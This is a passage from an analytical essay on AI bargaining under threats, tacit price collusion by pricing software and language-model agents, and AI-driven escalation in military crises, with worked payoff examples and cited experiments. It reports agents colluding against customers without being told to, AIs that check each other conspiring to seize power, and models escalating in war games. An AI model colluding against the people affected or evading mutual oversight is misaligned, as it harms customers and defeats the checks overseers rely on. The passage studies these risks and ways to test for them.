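To see why, start with a game in which Bob can run the clean process or press a button that gives him 40 and Alice 50. Bob can guarantee himself 40, Alice is sure of at least 50, and the total can't exceed 90, so Bob gets 40 and Alice gets 50. Next, let Bob destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By assumption, this doesn't change the outcome. Adding the dirty process and the dumping doesn't change it either, because each is equivalent to pressing the button and then destroying some of the payoffs. Finally,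 remove the button and the power to destroy, which leaves the original game. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most 40. He can still earn 40 with the dirty process, so he gets exactly 40 and Alice gets the other 50.

The resistance to threats has limits. Alice still has to pay Bob to stop harming her when the harm profits him, so he has a reason to look for profitable processes that happen to hurt her. If the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use.

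A more serious problem is a threat that does damage only if the target refuses. Suppose the first water company installs a device that automatically disables the second's pumps if talks fail. The table shows how many of the 100 units the first company then gets.

| Second company's payoff if talks fail | First company's share, Nash | First company's share, ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (no device) | 50 | 50 |
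| 5 | 60 | 62.5 |
| −1,000 | 100 | 65 |

The ROSE value does slightly worse than Nash's solution against the mild device, because it leaves out the 5 units the owner would lose by triggering it, but much better against the terrible one. A threatener can still gain by building such a device, but beyond a certain point it gains nothing more by making the device more harmful. That property is valuable to anyone worried about threats of extreme harm, even though the rule is far from threat-proof.

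### Refusing some unfair offers

An agent can use the ROSE value only if the other side accepts it, but it can adopt a simpler policy alone. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting a deal that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and failing to agree gives each 8. An agent should reject a deal that gives it 9 and its rival 14, since accepting would teach others to offer only that. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its rival, because the rival would have got 12 from a fair deal.

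When nobody can shrink the deal in this way, an agent can use chance. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose $5 each is fair. If the proposer wants to keep $6, Yudkowsky's answer, described in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better by offering an even split. The same reasoning applies to greedier proposals.

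| Proposer keeps | Accept with a probability just under | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Refusing every unfair offer would also deter proposers from making them, but the responder would get nothing whenever a proposer made an honest mistake. The drawback of the milder policy is that the responder still rejects more than one in six offers of $4, and a larger share of lower offers.

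Refusing a threat can do far more harm than losing a few dollars. Let k be what the threatener gets if the target gives in, f what it would get from a fair deal, and d what it gets if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. To make threatening a losing strategy, the target has to refuse with a probability above (k − f)/(k − d). Suppose the first water company demands 80 units and would otherwise disable the pumps. If it would get 50 from a fair deal and 25 after disabling the pumps, the target has to refuse with a probability above (80 − 50)/(80 − 25), or about 55%, so more than half of such threats would end with disabled pumps.

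The target can refuse less often if the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, a driver who dares gets 10 if the other swerves and −100 in a crash, and tossing a coin over who swerves is worth −5 to each. Refusing to swerve about 14% of the time is enough to make daring no better for the other driver than the coin toss. Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements unless she gets $150, has less to lose relative to what she could gain, so Bob's agent would have to refuse 60% of the time. A target that doesn't know the threatener's payoffs has to refuse more often to be safe.

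If threateners understood a policy of refusing to reward threats and believed the target would follow it, they would rarely make threats, so the target would rarely have to refuse one. But an agent that committed to its threat first, believing its target would give in, may still carry it out. The policy also does not deter a threatener that would rather carry out its threat than accept a fair deal.

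### When both sides think they are being fair

Both the policy of refusal and Yudkowsky's principle assume that the agent already knows what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when agents disagree about this. In its simplest game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. Option B gives the first player 4 and the second 1, and option S gives each of them 2. B has the larger total, while S is better for whoever is worse off. Tossing a coin between B and S gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each of the three answers follows from a respectable principle, and a company could train its agent on any of them.

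Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In two games with several defensible outcomes, they did somewhat worse if they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one of these games, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner.

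To fix this, the researchers gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. If a partner seemed to be following another principle on the agent's list, the agent picked again from that list instead of punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists shared no principle. But this flexibility lets a stubborn partner exploit the agent, because an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one the partner insists on.

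An agent can limit the damage without giving in completely by refusing offers it considers unfair only some of the time. Suppose one agent honestly believes that it deserves 55% of a resource and the other believes in an even split. The second accepts the offer of 45% with a probability just under 50/55, so the two agents lose about 9% of the value on average. If the first agent believed it deserved 80%, they would lose more than a third. In the game above, an agent that favours S could go along with B just under half the time.

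Readers of Yudkowsky's post debated a variant without randomness, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the first example, the agents would get 50% and 45%, losing only 5%. One reader objected that an agent could then cut its rival's share without losing anything itself, and that a spiteful agent would do so. Under Yudkowsky's rule, every step towards a more self-serving idea of fairness also reduces the payoff of the agent that takes it. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. None of this determines which outcomes belong in that set.

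### Trade between moral views

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explain why threats could matter so much for the long-run future. They doubt that most people will ever agree on what is best and act on it, and they place more hope in trade among people who disagree. If most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere, the minority could take the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Even a small group that cares about digital minds could offer the majority something in return for treating those minds well, if the majority would give up little by doing so.

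This works less well for views on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Agents with different views of this kind usually want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes and have little to offer each other.

Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources, and he is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They are also unsure whether groups with such different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last.

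The damage from executed threats would depend on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on bad things counts as much as one spent on good things, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98. If it counts 50 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 50 = 49, and above 99 times it is worse than nothing. Bad things could weigh that much because suffering matters more than happiness, or just because the same resources produce much more of them.

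It also matters whether there is a limit to how good the future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibilities, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| View of value | Would trade lead to a mostly great future? |
|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads added together, bads don't weigh much more | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads added together, bads weigh much more | Unlikely |
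| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less |
| No upper limit, bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others |
| No upper limit, bads weigh much more | Unlikely |

The first view does well because the goods exceed the limit by so much that subtracting some bads still leaves the total above it. If goods and bads count separately, each with its own limit, a vast civilisation may reach both limits, in which case the goods and bads cancel out. If no threats were carried out, a mostly great future would remain hard to reach through trade only on the views with no upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth trying hard for, even if that means sacrificing something else.

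This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it is little evidence of how likely the threats are. The two say that they have not looked into threats in much depth, and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats could encourage some. In a summary for Forethought, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of the best achievable. He also says his optimism about trade comes with a big caveat, which is that it leaves s-risks aside.

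In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader pointed out that, according to the series itself, threats and other obstacles will probably keep humanity from reaching a near-best future. The reader would prefer to aim for a future that is very good, easier to reach and hard to disrupt. The case for work against threats remains strong despite this criticism, since a merely good future is also worth protecting from extortion. Another reader thought the series assumes that the future will be good by default. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused and did not consider them very unlikely.

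### Ransoms and commercial deals

A policy of refusal is poorly suited to ordinary ransom attacks, even though extortion is its obvious near-term use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang spends $20,000 on each attack and demands $1 million to unlock a company's files. The attacks are profitable if more than 2% of victims pay. To deter the gang, victims would have to refuse almost every time, and each would suffer the losses from refusing while mostly future targets benefited. A hospital with locked patient records will rarely accept those losses voluntarily, which is the argument for a legal ban on paying.

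A ban that people only partly obey could make things worse. If it cut the share of victims who pay from 40% to 10%, the gang would still take in $100,000 per attack. The share of victims who lose their files would rise from 60% to 90%, so fewer companies would lose files only if attacks fell by more than a third. To judge a ban, we need evidence on whether real ransom bans reduce attacks that much. Better backups avoid the dilemma because a victim who has them loses little by refusing to pay.

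The experiments with language models described earlier don't show whether refusal deters threats, because no model had to decide whether to make a threat. A more useful test would let one model see another's record of refusals before deciding whether to threaten it, then count the threats and measure the harm.

The near-term case for studying disagreement about fairness is stronger. Companies already have reasons to train negotiating agents separately, and Stastny and colleagues show how such agents can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. Developers could reduce the losses by publishing which fairness principles their agents accept, or by handing the dispute to a person when two agents' principles don't overlap. The experiments used small games in which each agent knew the other's rewards, so they can't show how large the losses would be in real markets.

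### When a refusal could kill everyone

Someone who cares only about human survival should be wary of refusing threats at random. Suppose an AI threatens to set off a doomsday device unless it gets 80% of some resource. A fair deal would give it 50%, and it values its own destruction at −1,000, on a scale where each percent of the resource is worth 1. Refusing about 3% of the time would be enough to deter it. If that cut the chance of such a threat from 100% to 10%, the chance of extinction would still be about 0.3%, compared with zero if the target always gave in.

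The comparison changes if the concession itself could get people killed. With these numbers, refusal is the safer policy once each concession adds more than about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. This is a reason to study the question carefully and to prevent anyone from building doomsday devices, but not to build random refusal into any system that handles such threats.

### What refusal protects

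Upside-focused people lose something valuable each time they give in to a threat, and surrogate goals don't prevent this. Refusing to give in can prevent it, but some threats will then be carried out.

This example reuses the payoffs from the reservoir dispute, but the 100 units now stand for the future's resources. A target that always gives in is threatened every time and keeps 20 units. One that refuses 55% of the time keeps only about 12 on average when threatened. But if its policy deters nine threats out of ten, it gets its fair share of 50 in those nine cases, and its overall average is about 46. It also suffers an executed threat 5.5% of the time. If each executed threat does a further 100 units of moral harm, this policy is still clearly better than always giving in, which becomes better only if that harm exceeds about 476 units.

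A suffering-focused person may well put the harm above that level and prefer to give in. But this assumes that an agent that tries to give in to every threat never refuses one by mistake. If it mistook 10% of threats for bluffs, it would have threats carried out against it 10% of the time, nearly twice as often as the agent whose policy deters most threats. People with very different values could then support the same policy. The most important thing to find out is therefore how many threats the policy deters, and the theory doesn't determine it.

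Capable AIs may well work out for themselves how to bargain without rewarding threats, so refining bargaining policies now is less valuable. It is harder to make a refusal to give in credible before others commit to threats, and to stop them from building devices that carry out threats automatically. Upside-focused people have good reason to fund work on these harder problems, and more reason to do so than to fund the search for a better formula for dividing the gains.

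## Does work against AI collusion need any view about the far future?

Surrogate goals, safer commitments and fairer bargaining all help AIs reach deals with each other, but sometimes the deal itself is harmful. If the two water companies' agents stop fighting over the reservoir and start raising prices together, the companies gain at their customers' expense. People already lose money this way, so the near-term case for work against collusion is obvious. It is less clear whether someone who cares mainly about extinction or the far future should fund any of it.

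### Why nobody undercuts

Price-fixing agreements are illegal in most countries, but companies may not need an agreement to keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) uses "tacit collusion" for the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits without an explicit agreement. This works if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war that would cost it more than the cut brings in.

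Suppose each seller earns C per period while all of them keep prices high, and N per period if they compete. A seller that undercuts the others earns D for one period, after which everyone competes forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the price high is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which equals C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). So sellers keep their prices high if

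C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ D − δ(D − N), and therefore

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the immediate gain from undercutting, and the denominator is how far the undercutter's profit falls once the price war starts.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives numbers for a simulated market with four sellers, each of which pays 1 to make a unit. If they compete, the price is 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per period. If they price like a single monopolist, at 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. For high prices to be worth keeping, the discount factor must then be at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 4.00 and undercutting is worth only 1.86. A cut to about 1.60 would earn slightly more, 0.355, and raise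 the threshold to 0.56.

Real sellers are usually patient enough to pass this test. With a 10% annual interest rate and daily price changes, δ is about 0.9997. Customers are safer when sellers can't settle on a high price without talking or don't notice each other's price cuts in time. Pricing software could weaken both protections.

### From trial and error to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each action brings in each situation. Each program chose from 15 prices, based only on the previous period's prices. Nobody told them to collude, and they couldn't communicate. They ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with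 competing sellers. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. When the researchers lowered the discount factor, the weight placed on future profit, to 0.35, just below this market's threshold of about 0.4 for sustaining collusion, the share fell to 16%.

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, and few businesses could wait that long. Language models don't have this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but were lower with the one that reminded agents that undercutting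 a competitor usually increases sales. With the other prompt, which just repeated the importance of profit, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist.

The agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. But GPT-4 said no when they asked whether it would lead a merchant into collusion. A merchant could ask in good faith, believe the answer and still overcharge customers.

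Agents can also collude without setting prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which agents chose how much of two or more goods to sell and divided the markets among themselves.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence predates language-model agents. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time, such as reacting faster to rivals. A station's decision to adopt might depend on local conditions that also affect its profits, so they used adoption across its brand to predict whether it would adopt.

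Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. In their summary of the study, co-authors Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase for adopters at about 15%. Where all the stations in a small market adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none did.

If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The timing also fits collusion. In the working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a two-station market adopted the software. By then, each station was more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins in these markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about €32 a year for a driver who buys 1,000 litres.

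The study can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could coordinate their prices directly, while separate programs would have to learn to coordinate.

### What newer agents do

Collusion seems harder when agents have different goals or information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested sellers run by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made some sellers patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

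| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

This suggests that customers are fairly safe once a market has four or five sellers, but the results of other experiments conflict with this. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 periods, 20 times for each mix of models, using each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms that chose quantities also kept prices above the competitive level.

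Mixing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion in Lee's markets. Only the market with one agent from each of the four developers was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini agents were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others followed. The Gemini agents gained less from this than their Claude and DeepSeek rivals, which priced a few cents below them. So a regulator who fined whoever raised prices first would miss the sellers that profited most.

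Agents that can talk may collude more openly. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents with a communication channel coordinated their prices without being told to. In one simulation, prices rose as agents followed a leader, and in another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the start.

All these markets are simulations, and most of the models in them are much weaker than those released since. We don't yet have field data like the petrol data for language-model sellers. The experiments are a good reason to test for collusion in any particular market, but we can't estimate from them how common it is.

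### Hiding prices from rivals

Sellers can punish only the price cuts they notice. If they take k periods to respond, the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). In Lee's market with δ = 0.95, sellers can sustain high prices if the delay is at most 11 periods. German petrol stations must report price changes immediately so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Clark and Ershov point out that pricing software can use the same data to monitor rivals perfectly.

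Keppo and colleagues' experiment supports restricting data, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less access to data than the other. But they compared equal with unequal access, so hiding prices from both sellers might work less well. Removing a way for sellers to communicate may also help. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), sellers in a simulated auction, where buyers and sellers both made offers, colluded much more when they could message each other.

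Courts have begun to deal with software that shares private information. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City sued the hotels and Cendyn, which supplies the pricing program Rainmaker. The guests allege that the hotels gave the program unpublished data on room prices and occupancy, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A US appeals court found the claim plausible on 29 July 2026, according to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). The ruling rejects the idea that competitors are safe as long as they never communicate directly, though it doesn't establish that the hotels colluded.

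Rules on private data can't stop an agent from reading prices on a public website. Hiding those prices would also make it harder for customers to shop around, so sellers might raise them even without colluding.

### Paying sellers to break ranks

Authorities in many countries spare the first cartel member that confesses. This helps little with tacit collusion, since the sellers have no agreement to confess and may not know that their agents are colluding. An online marketplace could instead reward price cuts by moving the cheaper seller to the top of its search results. Fish and colleagues cite work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest on how platforms could use such designs against Q-learning sellers. Keppo and colleagues warn that language-model agents may need different rules.

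The formula gives the minimum reward. In Lee's market with δ = 0.95, a seller that expects a permanent price war needs a reward of about 2.1, more than ten times its profit per period from colluding. If the price war lasts only five periods before prices recover, about 0.36 is enough. Calvano and colleagues' programs punished price cuts only for a limited time, so a modest reward might have been enough to break up their cartels.

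Sellers could abuse a repeated reward by taking turns to collect it while keeping prices high the rest of the time. Some agents also may not respond to the reward. In Lee's settled mixed markets, Gemini agents cut their prices only about one time in five when newly undercut. Prices stayed high even though undercutting these agents carried little risk, so fear of punishment can't fully explain the high prices.

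### Testing how an agent reacts to a price cut

High prices alone don't show that sellers are colluding. In Lee's markets, four GPT agents hurt both their customers and themselves by letting prices drift above even the monopoly level, and they earned none of the extra profit.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) proposes a test that forces a seller to undercut and checks whether its rival punishes it. Tran and Yu copy a running market, including its agents and their random numbers, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut. Tran and Yu count this as enforcing a cartel if the rival responds more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would, and the cut doesn't pay.

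The test correctly identified agents that the researchers had told to punish. The researchers then trained small models against one of two rivals. Models whose rival copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish, while models whose rival often undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both groups could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit when playing copies of themselves, so nobody could have distinguished the two groups by profit alone. But only the models trained against the undercutting rival enforced a cartel, and they did so in four of nine training runs.

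Tran and Yu prompted nine models to set prices, without training them. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Their results weaken Fish and colleagues' evidence that their agents punished each other. That evidence relied partly on one agent's prices tracking the other's earlier prices, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that had no reason to punish anyone, because its instructions made only the current period count. Many agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so reading agents' notes isn't enough to show punishment either.

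Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. Regulators would need a copy of the program and its market, which a company may refuse to provide. A test that uses a single short price cut might miss programs that punish only large or lasting cuts. It would also clear programs that overcharge without punishing price cuts, so regulators would still need to check what customers pay. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

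### Rules that the platform enforces

Telling agents not to collude may do little unless someone enforces the rule. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models chose quantities, with 90 runs for each set of rules. An external system that enforced the rules reduced collusion, but a ban in the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a ban probably depends on the model and on how the ban is worded.

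Other steps a company takes to raise profits can also weaken a ban on collusion in the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that automatically improving agents' prompts can make collusion more stable, and that the collusion carries over to markets with different demand. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that oversight reduced collusion in the simulated auction, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

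A platform could also order sellers to replace agents that seem to be colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this with the model GPT-6-Luna in five two-seller markets, three of which became collusive. The researchers continued each collusive market for ten periods in three ways. Prices were in the collusive range in all 30 periods when the researchers kept the original agents, in nine when they replaced one agent, and in one when they replaced both. But the new agents started with prices above the monopoly level, so customers were no better off.

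The platform also has to want lower prices. One that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when sellers collude. Even a well-meaning platform could mistake a shared rise in costs for collusion. If oil becomes more expensive, for example, every petrol station has good reason to raise its price at about the same time.

### When cooperation hurts someone else

Lee's sellers are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where undercutting is defecting. Contracts and mediators helped Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperate in such games, and the same tools could help sellers maintain a cartel. Conditional commitments that might prevent a war could also bind companies to raise prices together. Tran and Yu's agents enforced cartels by copying their rivals' last moves, a simple strategy researchers have long admired for sustaining cooperation. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*,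 reports that price-fixing and sabotage were among the results when Anthropic tested how well agents cooperate.

One way to tell useful cooperation from collusion is to count the gains and losses of people outside the deal. In Lee's market, the four sellers together gain about 0.48 per period by charging the monopoly price instead of competing, while buyers lose about 0.66 under the same demand formula. Researchers who counted only the agents' profits would call this a success, but when buyers are included there is a net loss of 0.18. In the reservoir dispute, a settlement saves 40 units in court costs and need not harm anyone else, though lawyers may lose fees.

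Harm to outsiders can't be the only criterion. If several companies agree never to pay an extortionist, most people would approve, even though the agreement makes the extortionist worse off. We also need to ask whether the outsider loses something they had a fair claim to, such as a competitive price. People will disagree about some cases, so developers could require agents to record their agreements where affected people or a regulator can inspect and challenge them. This check would still miss secret or purely tacit deals.

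Developers could also test the difference directly by giving agents two games with identical payoffs for the players, where cooperation seriously harms bystanders in only one of them. An agent with the right habits would cooperate in the harmless game and compete in the harmful one. If an agent cooperates equally in both, training it to be more cooperative will probably make it more collusive too. The experiments described above don't include this comparison, which would be inexpensive to run.

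### Who should pay for which projects?

Near-term harm is enough to justify work on AI collusion in markets, whatever one believes about the far future or about whether suffering matters more than happiness. The German petrol study suggests that ordinary pricing software leads to higher costs for drivers, and companies are now giving language models similar jobs. The harm may extend to finance. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise. The main uncertainty is how often deployed agents collude, and collecting evidence on that should come before expensive remedies.

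Someone who cares only about human survival should fund work on AIs colluding against people, for example when several AIs that are supposed to check each other's work help each other seize power instead. AIs colluding to raise petrol prices won't cause extinction, but some research on market collusion could still help. A forced-deviation test, which makes one AI break ranks, could show whether another punishes it. Studies of groups that mix different models matter too, because copies of one model may all make the same choice. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, at least one would report it 65% of the time. Ten copies of one model that always made the same choice would report it only 10% of the time.

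Other market remedies would work poorly against an AI takeover. The theory of tacit collusion relies on sellers meeting repeatedly, but a successful takeover might happen only once. Suppose each AI values a takeover at 1,000 and gives the plot a 20% chance of success. A reward for reporting it would have to be worth more than 200 to an AI that expects nothing if the plot fails, and the AI would have to trust people to pay. Rules enforced by a platform also stop working if the AIs gain control of the platform. Research on petrol prices or search rankings would therefore be a poor use of money for someone focused on extinction.

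Such a person might even want competition law to allow some agreements that raise prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases of new capabilities for safety reasons. Customers might wait longer for better products, but everyone could be safer. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Research that helps regulators tell a real safety agreement from a cartel would be useful for both near-term and extinction-focused reasons.

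On upside-focused grounds, ordinary price-fixing also matters little unless it leads to a lasting concentration of wealth or power. The larger worry is that AIs will reach a stable, peaceful deal about the future that leaves most people out. Work on cooperation could make this more likely. In the earlier comparison, Project C moved 2 percentage points of probability from a costly war to a deal, for a gain of 0.8 on the upside-focused view. Suppose its tools also help AIs exclude people, and that a future with such exclusion is worth 20, while a good deal is worth 100. The project then does more harm than good if it moves more than 1 percentage point of probability from a good deal to that future.

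Someone who cares only about survival sees no value in Project C, so they should oppose it if it adds any risk that AIs will work together to kill people. Upside-focused people have more to gain from keeping the project and making it safer. They should fund tests of whether agents stop cooperating when cooperating hurts outsiders. They could reasonably support tools that help AIs keep promises to each other only if the agents pass those tests.

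## Is keeping AI from escalating crises justified by present dangers alone?

AIs that collude harm others by cooperating, but the usual danger in a military crisis is that cooperation breaks down and the dispute escalates, meaning that it becomes more violent or spreads. A quarrel over a fishing boat might lead to warning shots and then air strikes, and then draw in allies. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and much of the research on AI in crises is about how far up such a ladder models will go.

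In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story on CNN, attributing it to their sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. We can't infer from one near miss how often this happens, but in this case the error spread even though a person was supervising the model.

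### Four routes to a war nobody planned

The false report shows one way AI could escalate a crisis, by misreading evidence about another country's actions. Enemies can also cause such errors deliberately. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A government that dismisses a real reassurance as fake may escalate as readily as one that believes a fake threat.

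AI advice may also favour force. If a model recommends an air strike where a human adviser would have recommended a warning, a leader who sees the strike listed first may start to treat it as the normal option.

Speed is dangerous even when the advice is good. A commander who expects the enemy's AI to produce a plan of attack within a minute has a reason to approve a plan just as fast and skip the hour of checking that would have exposed a mistake.

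The fourth route is a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. Suppose two countries' automated defences respond to each attack with one 20% stronger, and each response takes ten seconds. If officers need five minutes to understand what is happening, the systems will have made 30 responses by then, the last about 237 (1.2³⁰) times as strong as the original attack. If each response were instead 10% weaker than the attack before it, the last would be about 4% as strong as the original.

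Even if neither country wants a stronger response and both systems aim to respond in exact proportion, the result is the same if each overestimates the other's attacks by 20%.

### What soldiers already ask of language models

More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Soldiers are allowed to use the military version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Much of this use is probably office work, and the number of users doesn't show how many ask for advice about using force.

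Other systems are closer to combat. According to Defense One (2026), Palantir's Maven generates targets, matches them with munitions and assesses the damage after a strike. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) discusses US use of Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Two experts told Euronews that they knew of no public information showing that China had integrated AI into its military, which is weak evidence that it hasn't. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that some senior US officers have urged caution while the Trump administration pushes for more AI on the battlefield.

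### The first war games

Researchers can't start a real crisis to see what a model would do, so they use war games. These games don't commit anyone to accepting the outcome, unlike the simulated wars that might one day replace real ones.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. Another model described the consequences of their actions, and the researchers scored how escalatory the actions were. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that Xu and colleagues found similar results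 in 2025 with 12 newer models.

High escalation scores show that models are worse than people only if people score lower in the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This comparison tells us more about using models as advisers than a game without people does. But the models are now several generations old, and experts who know they are playing a game may take risks they would avoid in office.

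### Payne's nuclear crises

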